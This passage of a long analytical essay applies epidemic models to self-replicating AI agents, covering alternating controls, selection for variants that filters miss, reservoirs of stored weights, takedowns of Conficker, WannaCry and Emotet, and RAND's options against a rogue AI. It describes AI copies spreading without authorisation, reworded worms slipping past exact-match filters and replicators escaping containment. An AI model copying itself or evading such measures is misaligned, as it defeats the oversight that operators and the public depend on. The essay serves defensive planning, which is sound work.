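Defenders may change their measures over time, perhaps because staff can focus on only one part of a network at a time. Cadotte shows that alternating between two controls can make a population grow, even when either control alone would eliminate it.

In the smallest example, there are two kinds of copy and each lasts one generation. Say that copies on household devices can set up new copies only on cloud servers, and copies on cloud servers only on household devices, two each time. Rule A stops the cloud copies from setting up others, and rule B stops the household copies. The outbreak starts with 100 household copies:

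| Generation | Rule A throughout | Rule B throughout | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 household | 100 household | 100 household |
| 1 | 200 cloud | 0 | 200 cloud |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 400 household |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 800 cloud |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 household |

Each rule ends the outbreak within two generations if defenders keep using it. When defenders alternate between the rules, the copies are always in the place the current rule leaves open.

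Cadotte writes the rules as matrices that turn one generation's numbers into the next. With cloud copies listed first, A has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and B has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Applying either matrix twice in a row leaves no copies. Applying A and then B multiplies the household copies by four, a doubling in each generation.

This example is extreme because the rules have to change in step with the copying. If defenders kept the same rule for one extra generation, the population would die out. But growth does not depend on the zeros in the matrices. Cadotte replaces each zero with 0.1, so every kind of copy leaves a few successors of both kinds under both rules. Either rule alone then shrinks the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, while alternating them still doubles it.

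Keeping each rule in place for at least two generations solves the problem in this version. The total can more than double in the first generation after a change, but by the end of the second it is at most 61% of what it was before the change. The right schedule therefore depends on the generation interval. For the replicator on TV boxes, which needs 3 to 6 days to set up each copy, two generations would take at least 6 to 12 days. Agents that pass on instructions in messages could go through two generations in minutes.

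Defenders can also look for a fixed weight for each kind of copy such that every rule lowers the weighted total. If such weights exist, the population declines whatever order the rules are used in. No weights work for both A and B, because rule A lowers the total only if one household copy counts for more than two cloud copies, and rule B only if one cloud copy counts for more than two household copies. Using both rules at once avoids this problem, since no copy could then set up another.

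### Survivors that a measure affects least

If a partial measure affects some copies less than others, the less affected copies become a larger share of the population. Suppose ordinary copies have an R of 3, while one copy in a thousand belongs to a variant with an R of 2. Without any measure, the variant's share shrinks each generation. Defenders then introduce a filter that cuts the R of ordinary copies to 1.2 but does not detect the variant.

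The ratio of variant to ordinary copies now rises by two thirds each generation. The variant makes up 14% of the population after ten generations and 96% after twenty, by which time the average R has risen from 1.2 to 1.97. A forecast based on the first few generations would predict 38-fold growth over twenty generations, but the population would grow about 1,100-fold. The filter would still have slowed growth a great deal, since at an R of 3 the population would have grown more than three-billion-fold if targets never ran out.

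This kind of selection occurs because the measure affects some copies more than others. If the filter had cut both values of R by 60%, the variant would have had an R of 0.8 and died out. Measures that apply to all copies alike, such as a general limit on new connections, may therefore stay effective longer than filters that recognise particular text or code. Cadotte makes a related point about safety certificates. A population's average rate of unauthorised copying can rise above a certified limit without any agent changing its behaviour, if the agents that copy more become more common.

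#### Evidence from imperfect vaccines

Vaccines that protect only partly are the best-studied case of this problem. In the model Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues present in *Imperfect vaccination*, vaccines that slow a parasite's growth inside its host select for more virulent parasites, which can make the disease more common and prevent its eradication. Vaccines that lower the chance of infection select against virulence and may make eradication easier.

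In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) argue that a strain that kills its host quickly cuts short its own spread. A vaccine that keeps the host alive without blocking transmission removes this disadvantage. They tested this with Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. The vaccines farmers have used against it since 1970 prevent illness but not infection.

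The researchers first infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with five strains of the virus. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Vaccinated birds shed less virus at any given time but lived much longer. For the deadliest strain, vaccination raised the total amount of virus shed per bird by several orders of magnitude.

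Read and colleagues then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died before infecting any companions, but vaccinated birds carrying those strains infected all of their companions, which then died. The vaccine had lowered the rate of transmission but lengthened the infection so much that R rose from zero to a positive value. A third, slightly less deadly strain spread to every companion even without vaccination, so a small difference in lethality was enough to change the result.

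Read and colleagues say their experiments do not show that vaccination made the virus more virulent in the first place. Poultry farming changed in other ways over the same decades, and some of those changes would also have favoured deadlier strains. A later review, *Livestock disease resilience*, says that direct evidence from transmission studies is still lacking. It also describes an experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds than from unvaccinated ones. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* suggests this is because vaccinated birds often carry less virus and so expose others to a lower dose. Both effects can be real. A lower dose helps birds that would have caught the virus anyway, but vaccinated birds also live longer, which exposes others to strains that would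 otherwise have died with their hosts.

In *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) re-examined the original model by Gandon and colleagues and concluded that it applies more narrowly than it seems to. The model rests on the assumption that a virus held back by a vaccine evolves to grow faster, which makes it more dangerous to the unvaccinated. But the virus may instead evolve to evade the vaccine, which need not make it more dangerous to them. Bull and Antia also note that almost a century of human vaccination has produced no major increase in virulence, though whooping cough may be a smaller exception.

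The closest parallel in AI is a measure that blocks an infected agent's harmful actions but not its messages, such as the limit on commands in the *AgentWorm* experiments. If operators usually discover an infection by the damage it does, such a limit could let infected agents run for longer. More destructive versions that operators would otherwise have noticed could then spread. The experiments did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to combine limits on harmful actions with a separate way of detecting infection.

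#### Do AI replicators vary and inherit?

Selection requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of successors. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning from a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape. The warning is too strong, because an imperfect control selects for these traits only if copies inherit differences in how it affects them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that AI is further from Darwinian evolution than the study suggests.

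The replicators in Air and colleagues' experiments copied model weights exactly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that exact copies cannot evolve, because selection has nothing to act on. Hintze therefore built very small language models that reproduce with errors. Each model writes out a program that trains a new model to write the same program, and any mistakes in the text pass to the next generation.

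In a population of 100 such models competing for computing power, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, after two mutations spread to every surviving model. This meets all three requirements for selection, but it also suggests that selection can limit further evolution. Most mutations were harmful, so selection favoured accurate copying, which leaves less variation for later. In another of Hintze's experiments, where models copied and altered their own weights, 12 populations disabled the line of code that made the alterations and stopped evolving.

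Larger models are much harder to reproduce this way, so evolving them by this method is not feasible for now. Hintze trained a copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on text the original had produced. After about two days on a data-centre GPU, the copy's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks was only about a third of the original's.

Instructions are much easier to vary than weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that used the same model but different written instructions. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that received an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions.

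In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token of output, agents came to use about half as many tokens and their accuracy fell to 10%, although the rules did not reward wrong answers. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy ended at 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so selection probably explains most of the difference between the markets. This suggests that a control on one trait, such as a limit on computing power, can also change traits that nobody meant to affect.

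The experiment shows that written instructions can carry inherited differences, which matters for replicators made of small text files. It does not show that agents would evolve on their own, because the researchers supplied the copying, the variation and the rule for choosing parents. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry distinguishes breeding under human control from blind selection in the wild, and this experiment is closer to breeding.

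Other experiments show parts of the same process. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) cites a study in which a poisoned component persisted for 8 to 21 generations in self-modifying coding agents, which is evidence of inheritance. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, reworded versions of the worm did not spread as far, but they could get past exact-match filters. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, copies left notes for later ones, which is a way to pass on what a copy has learned and can improve a lineage without random variation.

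Capable replicators may not need to evolve to get around a partial measure. Each copy of the worm that Guan and colleagues built works out its own attacks, so it may find a way past a patch by itself. If a measure starts losing its effect, defenders would need to find out whether resistant copies are becoming more common or all copies are adapting. Removing the resistant lineage could restore the measure's effect in the first case, but in the second the remaining copies would soon find the same way around it.

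## What it takes to eliminate the threat

If defenders bring R below 1 even though some copies adapt or resist, the population starts to shrink, but it may take a long time to disappear and may come back. Public health has separate terms for the possible end points. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives definitions from a 1997 workshop that distinguish a disease from the infection that causes it. The same distinction matters for software, because a program can lose its ability to do harm and still spread.

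| Term | Meaning in public health | Equivalent for AI copies | Do measures have to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases fall to a locally acceptable level | The number of active copies stays at a tolerable level | Yes |
| Elimination of disease | Nobody in a given area falls ill | Copies may still run in a network but do no harm there | Yes |
| Elimination of infection | Nobody in a given area becomes infected | No copy is active in one network | Yes |
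| Eradication | Nobody anywhere becomes infected | No copy is active anywhere | Not for a disease |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | No stored copy is left either | No |

Dowdle's example of eradication is smallpox, and there is no example of extinction. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox even though laboratories still held the virus, because few laboratories had it and governments knew which ones. Stored AI copies could be on any number of disks with unknown owners, so defenders could not safely end their measures when the last active copy disappeared. A conference proposal published by the CDC would let a region end its measures once it no longer risks importing the disease. For an AI replicator, that risk lasts as long as someone keeps the files.

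### The long decline

Suppose that 10,000 copies are active, each sets up 0.18 new copies a day, and the removal rate is 0.20 a day. R is then 0.9 and the population shrinks by about 2% a day. The time until one copy is left is

t = ln(10,000)/0.02,

or about 460 days. Every tenfold reduction takes 115 days, so getting from ten copies to one takes as long as getting from 10,000 to 1,000. If defenders cut the copying rate to 0.10 a day, R would be 0.5 and the whole decline would take 92 days.

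These figures are averages, and chance matters again when few copies remain. In a simple branching model with an R of 0.9 and the same rates, there is a 90% chance that no copies are left on day 460. If any are left, there are about ten. Half of such outbreaks would be over by day 364, but defenders would have to wait until about day 575 to be 99% sure that no copies remained.

The calculation also assumes that removal stays as effective as it was at the start, which is optimistic. Defenders usually find the most visible copies first, and an organisation may move its staff to other work once the damage stops. If the removal rate fell from 0.20 to 0.17 a day, R would rise to 1.06 and the number of copies would start to grow again.

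### Copies that keep arriving

A network can have an R below 1 and never be free of copies, because new ones keep entering from outside. If F copies arrive in each generation, the population settles where arrivals make up for the shortfall in reproduction:

N = F/(1 − R).

With ten arrivals per generation, about 100 copies are active at an R of 0.9 and about 20 at an R of 0.5. Lowering R further reduces the number but can't bring it to zero, because ten more copies arrive every generation. To eliminate the threat, defenders have to shut off the source of these arrivals.

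The source of unauthorised copies may also grow. Cadotte considers agents that are allowed to copy themselves, with a small fraction of the copies starting outside the authorised environment. Suppose the authorised population grows by 10% per generation and one unauthorised copy appears for every 1,000 authorised agents. If the unauthorised copies have an R of 0.9, their number settles at 0.5% of the authorised population and then grows with it at 10% per generation. Cutting their R to 0.5 lowers the share to 0.17% but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Every unauthorised lineage dies out in this example, so a defender who tracked only individual lineages would think the controls were working.

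A source that fades slowly can still do a lot of harm. Cadotte shows that if arrivals fall in proportion to 1/t, the number of active copies tends towards zero, but the total over all generations grows without limit.

New targets, like new copies, can sustain a threat. The Mozi botnet is a network of infected devices, such as routers and video recorders, that an attacker can control. In late 2023, an update from an unknown sender replaced the malware on infected devices with a program that shut it down, and many observers called this a complete takedown. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025. Earlier studies had reported averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

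The average Mozi infection was visible for 49 hours, and half were visible for less than 11. If infections lasted about that long, the population replaced itself roughly 150 times during the study without shrinking much, so each infection must have led to about one other on average. The malware had not changed. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that owners were not patching their devices or that vulnerable devices kept joining the internet. At one provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025, possibly because old devices had come online.

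### Escape while numbers fall

A shrinking population still makes new copies, and any of them could differ in a way that restores growth. N copies with an R below 1 produce NR/(1 − R) further copies before they die out. The table assumes 1,000 copies at the start and one growth-restoring change in every 10,000 new copies:

| R | Further copies | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
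| 0.95 | 19,000 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 2,300 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

A changed copy that escapes the measures may not start a new outbreak. In the simple branching model, if that copy has an R of 1.5, its line has a two-thirds chance of dying out early. The chance that growth resumes is therefore about 26% if the original copies have an R of 0.9, and 3% if they have an R of 0.5. These figures use an invented escape rate of one in 10,000, which nobody has measured for AI replicators. The real rate could be much higher if copies work out their own attacks, and selection would favour any variant that the measures affect less.

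Deleting copies once achieves more when R is below 1. While R is above 1, deleting 90% of them only delays growth, by about a week in the earlier example. At an R of 0.9, the same deletion shortens the decline by 115 days and reduces the expected number of escapes from 0.9 to 0.09, provided the surviving copies are no more resistant than the deleted ones. Defenders who can do both should probably lower R first, then delete as many copies as they can find.

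### Stored copies and proof of absence

Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test sensitive enough to detect infection that could spread, and no reservoir of the pathogen outside humans. The third condition is hard to meet for AI copies because a file can survive without an active host.

Published weights are the most obvious reservoir, because taking a model off a download site does not affect the copies people already have. The weights cannot replicate without the surrounding software and instructions, but those files are much smaller and easier to keep. The inability to recall published weights also limits what defenders can gain from early access to a new model. Some respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey argued that publishing the weights later would cancel much of that benefit.

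A company that backs up an infected server and restores it six months later may also restore the replicator and restart the outbreak. If it keeps backups for a year, it would have to check them for at least a year after the last active copy disappeared. Dormant copies can also restart an outbreak, whether they are set to activate on a certain date or are on a machine that is switched off. Similarly, later agents found and used the files that OpenAI's agents left in the package store in July 2026.

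The damage a stored copy does depends on which measures defenders have kept in place. If R is still 0.5 when somebody restarts a stored copy, it leads to an average of two copies in total, including itself. If defenders have dropped their measures and R is back at 4.5, it has a 78% chance of starting a new outbreak. Defenders would therefore have to keep their measures in place after the last active copy is gone.

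Verifying that no copies are left would also be difficult. If inspectors check n randomly chosen machines and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all machines are infected. To show that fewer than 100 copies remain among a billion machines, they would have to check 30 million. If their test missed half of the copies, they would need to check 60 million. Even then, they would not have shown that none remained.

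Waiting for copies to reveal themselves takes fewer resources than searching for them. Mohammed and colleagues monitored blocks of unused internet addresses, which have no legitimate reason to receive traffic. Their smaller monitor, with roughly 2,300 addresses, missed 172,706 of the hosts they had found by querying the Mozi botnet directly. A larger one, with tens of thousands of addresses, picked up all but 6,065 of these. This method works well for Mozi because infected devices constantly try other addresses. An AI agent that studies a network before choosing a target might never contact an unused address, and a dormant copy would not contact anything. A lack of traffic to the monitored addresses would therefore be much weaker evidence of elimination for an AI replicator than for Mozi.

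### Conficker, WannaCry and Emotet

Three well-documented takedowns show how these problems arise in practice. None involved AI, and people wrote and updated all three programs, so they are better evidence about clean-up than about how an AI replicator would behave.

#### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and initially spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. About a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new domain names each day, and later at 50,000. An industry working group tried to register or block these names before the attackers could use them, and largely succeeded, apart from two slips in March 2009. The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet.

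Conficker, however, could spread without instructions from the attackers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked the worm in 62 countries using records of infected machines contacting the working group's domains. In a typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the group had cut off the attackers. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

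After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a median of 37% a year, ranging from about 23% to over 50% across countries. At 37% a year, going from a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years. Some governments and industry groups had set up national centres to notify owners through their internet providers and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on the growth, peak or decline of the worm.

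Conficker infections persisted for mostly mundane reasons. Two North American internet providers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and that others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Some providers may also have thought a botnet without a controller was too harmless to act on, which would be a mistake because the machines were still vulnerable to other attacks. About 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. That figure is uncertain because IP addresses change, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

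In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so much of its decline may reflect people replacing old computers. Asghari and colleagues recommend automatic updates and clean-up, which do not depend on owners responding to a notice. Automatic measures seem even more relevant to an AI replicator on household devices, because the owners may not know that their devices can run a model.

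#### WannaCry

WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, had a weakness that Conficker lacked. It tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. In May 2017 a researcher registered the address without knowing what it would do, which halted the attack after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti. They estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, about 100 times the damage WannaCry did.

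The WannaCry kill switch brought R to nearly zero for every copy that could reach its address, and nobody had to find the infected machines first, but it did not remove the worm from them. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes the widely reported figure of 200,000 affected systems as conservative. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports that, long after the outbreak, the kill switch's address received more than 17 million contacts in one week from over 630,000 IP addresses. If the kill switch had gone offline, the dormant copies could have started encrypting files.

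Versions that escaped the kill switch appeared almost at once. The security blog msuiche describes one with a different kill-switch address, which the blog's author quickly registered, and another with no kill switch. The second version dates from 14 May, two days after the outbreak began. It could still spread, but its encryption part was broken and nobody had yet seen it in the wild.

By 2019, variants of this kind made up nearly all WannaCry detections. The security company Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread WannaCry in August of that year. IT-Online reports that the company had detected the original only 40 times but had identified 12,480 variants. Sophos researchers examined about 2,700 samples, which accounted for 98% of detections, and found that all of them bypassed the kill switch and had lost the ability to encrypt files.

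In Dowdle's terms, defenders had largely eliminated the disease but not the infection. They were partly lucky, because a variant can bypass the kill switch and still be able to encrypt files. Selection may also have helped, because owners notice when a worm encrypts their files and usually do something about it, whereas a harmless version can run for years. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* says that the newer variants could stay hidden longer than the original.

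#### Emotet

The operation against Emotet came closest to removing every active copy. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its network of several hundred servers and redirected infected machines to servers run by the police, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April they used this control to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* quotes a participant who said the team had also found and taken all the operators' backups.

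Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, reports seeing only remnants of Emotet in the weeks after the January takedown, then nothing new until 15 November. Emotet came back when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines TrickBot had already infected (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). TrickBot had survived a takedown of its own, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims since that takedown. The police had designed their file to cut machines off from Emotet, and it left other malware in place.

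The takedown still kept Emotet inactive for almost ten months, and the new botnet took time to grow. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and early March 2022, most of them added from January onwards. The old botnet had infected more than 1.6 million devices over its lifetime. But Emotet was not gone, even after more than six months without any sign of it following the mass uninstall. Its operators were still free and could still produce the program, and another botnet could distribute it. Defenders against an AI replicator would likewise have to remove both the replicator and any other software that could reinstall it.

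### Tools for removal on a global scale

If a replicator spread worldwide, defenders might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three: nuclear detonations that destroy electronics, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and considers only options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He calls the analysis preliminary and does not estimate what share of copies any option would remove.

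| Option | Main obstacle | Collateral damage | Likely effect on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude nuclear detonations | About 150 needed to cover a tenth of the world's land | Power, communications and computing; risk of nuclear war | Destroys some; survivors and backups could restart growth |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Needs control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the US | Finance, public safety, traffic control and other services | Slows or stops copying; removes none |
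| Shutting down the domain name system | Needs control of 12 organisations, three of them outside the US | Similar, once stored address records expire | Probably slows copying only slightly |
| Disconnecting exchange points and cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 cables | Similar; could isolate whole regions | Slows copying; removes none |
| AI tools that compete for computing power | Speculative; the rogue AI might defeat them | Would also use up computing power that people need | Slows copies; removes none directly |
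| AI tools that hunt and delete copies | Speculative; may be hard to control | The tools could become a threat themselves | Could remove copies |

#### Nuclear detonations

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong enough pulse across about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless, metal-clad building would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings.

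This would be an extreme form of deleting copies once. It would probably also lower R for a time by leaving fewer working machines to copy to. But it would damage the equipment people need to find the surviving copies, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of an attack. Vermeer doubts that it is viable.

#### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three ways of disrupting it. The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that other networks use to direct traffic. Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system would stop most lookups of website names after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though much of it could be rerouted.

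Vermeer stresses that all three would at best contain the AI, and that people would then have to eradicate it without using the internet. In the earlier throttle example, cutting the copying rate by 90%, to 0.045 a day, reversed the growth because removal continued at 0.10 a day. If a shutdown had the same effect, 10,000 copies would still take about 167 days to fall to one. If the shutdown also cut defenders' removal rate to 0.04 a day, R would be 1.125 and the population would keep growing.

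People could not keep the internet switched off for long without severe harm. If they restored it with ten copies left and the old rates returned, the population would be back at 10,000 in about 20 days.

#### Using AI against AI

The two AI tools are what Vermeer calls "digital vermin" and hunter/killer AI. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto machines and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs, which would slow it but not delete it. Hunter/killer AI would spread to infected machines and remove the rogue AI's copies, making it the only option among the three types designed mainly to raise the removal rate. It might have more computing power than the rogue AI, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to take over machines one by one.

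A tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI may also be too independent for people to control. Both kinds of tool would spread by themselves, so defenders would need a way to eliminate them afterwards. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into digital vermin but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it. The WannaCry variants are another reason not to rely on a kill switch.

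Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but concludes that no existing tool can reliably deal with a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. The study leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would probably do less damage where defenders know where the copies are. Vermeer also recommends that governments agree on joint responses before a crisis, since many of the obstacles in the table arise when one country has to act alone.

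## Is slowing worthless without elimination?

Defenders who cannot eliminate a threat may still be able to slow it. People disagree about whether that is worth doing, and the case against it rests on four premises:

1. The measure leaves R above 1, so the threat keeps growing.
2. The serious loss comes when the threat reaches a certain size, and nobody can undo it.
3. Nothing that arrives in the time gained will bring R below 1.
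4. Delay does not reduce the loss by itself.

If all four are true, the measure delays the loss but does not prevent it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI development, arguing that someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon would still be in danger at 50 km/h and needs to stop the car. The comparison also suggests that slowing down is enough if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop in time, since a slower car stops in a shorter distance. In Häggström's fog, drivers can hardly see their own hands, so slowing down is not enough.

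### Whether growth continues

A small population can die out even when R is above 1. In the simple branching model, the line from a single copy dies out with probability 1/R, which is 22% at an R of 4.5 and 89% at an R of 1.125. A measure that cuts R from 4.5 to 1.125 would only delay the growth of a large population, but it would prevent most outbreaks that start from one copy. It has to be in place early, because the chance that all lines die out falls to 31% with ten copies already active and to less than one in 100,000 with a hundred.

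A defender of the first premise can reply that escapes recur. If one copy escapes each month, the first lasting outbreak begins after an average of 1.3 months at an R of 4.5 and nine months at an R of 1.125. The measure still only delays the threat, but for much longer than one would estimate from the growth rate alone.

A limited supply of targets is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose that a million devices are vulnerable, that cleaned devices can be reinfected, and that the serious loss requires 500,000 infected devices at once. The number of infected devices settles at about 667,000 if R is 3 and at about 333,000 if R is 1.5. A measure that lowers R from 3 to 1.5 therefore prevents the loss, even though R stays above 1.

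This works only if R and the supply of targets stay the same. New devices, resistant survivors or cooperation between copies could later push the threat above the dangerous size, so defenders would have to keep measuring R.

### Harm from many copies and harm from one

The second premise fits some kinds of harm much better than others. When a worm encrypts files, the damage rises roughly with the number of machines it reaches, and most companies can eventually rebuild their systems. There is no single outbreak size at which everything is lost, and every machine that escapes infection reduces the total damage.

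Harm of this kind can usefully be counted in copy-days, where one copy-day is one copy active for one day. The earlier example had 100 copies, a copying rate of 0.45 a day and a removal rate of 0.10 a day. Suppose that something ends that outbreak on day 30. Without a partial measure, the total by then would be about 10.4 million copy-days. With copying halved, it would be about 33,000. Slowing would reduce the harm roughly 300-fold, even though R would still be 2.25 and the number of copies would keep growing until day 30.

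Other harm might need only one copy. A single agent could, for example, help someone to build a weapon or damage a system that many people depend on. If each copy has the same small chance of causing such a loss on any given day, the total risk depends on copy-days as well:

| Chance per copy per day | Chance of the loss by day 30, no measure | Chance of the loss by day 30, copying halved |
|---|---|---|
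| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 28% |
| 1 in a million | almost 100% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.03% |

These chances are invented, but they show that slowing can matter a great deal even when one copy is enough to cause the loss. Slowing stops mattering when each copy's chance of causing the loss is so high that even a small population will probably cause it. Defenders would then have to prevent the first escape or remove the ability to do the harm.

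The calculation treats copies as independent, which makes slowing look more useful. If all copies run the same model, and that model either can or cannot cause the loss, copies beyond the first few add little to the risk. An outbreak of 4,000 copies might then be nearly as dangerous as one of 4 million.

### The race to remove copies

Whether the argument holds usually depends on the third premise. Suppose responders need some time to organise and can then remove 5,000 copies a day, on top of the removals already happening. Their capacity is fixed, but the population's daily net growth is r times its size. They can therefore shrink the population only if they start before it reaches 5,000/r copies, the size at which it adds 5,000 copies a day.

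| | No measure | Copying halved |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (r) per day | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Largest population that 5,000 removals a day can shrink | about 14,300 | 40,000 |
| Last day to start | 14 | 48 |
| Last day to start with 50,000 removals a day | 21 | 66 |
| Population on day 30 | 3.6 million | about 4,300 |

Without the partial measure, responders who started on day 14 would clear the outbreak in about eight days, but if they started a day later they would never catch up. If they needed 30 days to organise, they would face 3.6 million copies and would have to remove more than 1.2 million a day just to stop the growth. With copying halved, the same responders would arrive with 18 days to spare. The partial measure therefore determines whether they can eliminate the threat, even though it never brings R below 1.

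Slowing extends the deadline by 34 days here. About 26 of those days come from the population taking longer to reach any given size. The other eight come from responders being able to cope with a larger population, because each copy adds fewer others per day. Without slowing, hiring enough responders to make ten times as many removals a day would extend the deadline by less than a week.

The measure has to start early, though. If defenders halved the copying rate only on day 10, when there were already about 3,300 copies, the deadline would fall on about day 30 instead of day 48.

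How much slowing is enough depends on how long the response takes to prepare. Defenders would have to cut copying by 55% if the response took 60 days to prepare, 69% if it took six months, and 73% if it took a year. All three cuts are smaller than the 78% needed to reverse the growth, so even a slow response may arrive in time if defenders can get close to that threshold.

Responders may also expand their capacity while they work. Suppose they can remove only one copy a day at first, but their capacity doubles every three and a half days, a growth rate of 0.20 a day. They would fall further behind an unslowed threat, which grows at 0.35 a day. If a partial measure slows that growth to 0.125, their capacity exceeds the threat's net daily growth from about day 34, even if they have removed nothing by then. The measure therefore has to bring the threat's growth rate below that of the responders'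 capacity, which can be much easier than bringing it below zero. Software that finds and removes copies could plausibly expand this fast for a while, but teams of people could not.

Defenders of the third premise can reasonably reply that responders can't remove 5,000 copies a day without finding them, and they may not know where the copies are. Conficker survived for years after its controllers lost contact with it, which shows that time alone may not produce an effective clean-up.

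Even so, slowing is worthless only if the premise is close to certain. Suppose nobody knows when an effective response will be ready, and it is equally likely to arrive on any day, with an average wait of one year. The chance that it arrives before the deadline is about 4% without the measure and 12% if the measure halves copying. Defenders would still probably lose, but if the loss is very large, this modest improvement of eight percentage points may be worth a lot.

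### The trading pause of May 2010

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a rare case in which a very short delay was enough. Falling prices prompted more selling and drove buyers away, which made prices fall further. Between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, one large seller sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all fundamental sellers together sold about 80,000 contracts in that time, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. In a fund that tracks the same index, standing orders to buy had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

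At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The pause gave other traders time to notice that prices were low and place orders. It did not remove the original seller, whose program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

The third premise was therefore false in this market, because buyers who could reverse the fall already existed and needed only a few seconds to act. In other cases it would sometimes be true. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, advisers to US regulators thought the pause had worked well but five seconds could be too short after a major news event. If the news gave buyers a good reason to stay away, prices would probably keep falling when trading resumed.

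An AI outbreak has no obvious equivalent of the buyers who return to a market when prices fall. Defenders would have to prepare a way to reverse the outbreak themselves, such as software that isolates unsafe agents. A short automatic pause in messages between agents could then be enough, as a short trading pause was for the E-Mini. Without such preparation, the agents would read the same messages when the pause ended.

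### What delay is worth by itself

Ecologists and foresters often slow invasive species that they do not expect to eliminate. The gypsy moth, now also called the spongy moth, escaped near Boston in the late 1860s. Its caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) report that early attempts to eradicate the moth failed, and so did an attempt to stop it at a barrier zone along the Hudson River valley from 1923 to 1941. Later efforts aimed to slow it.

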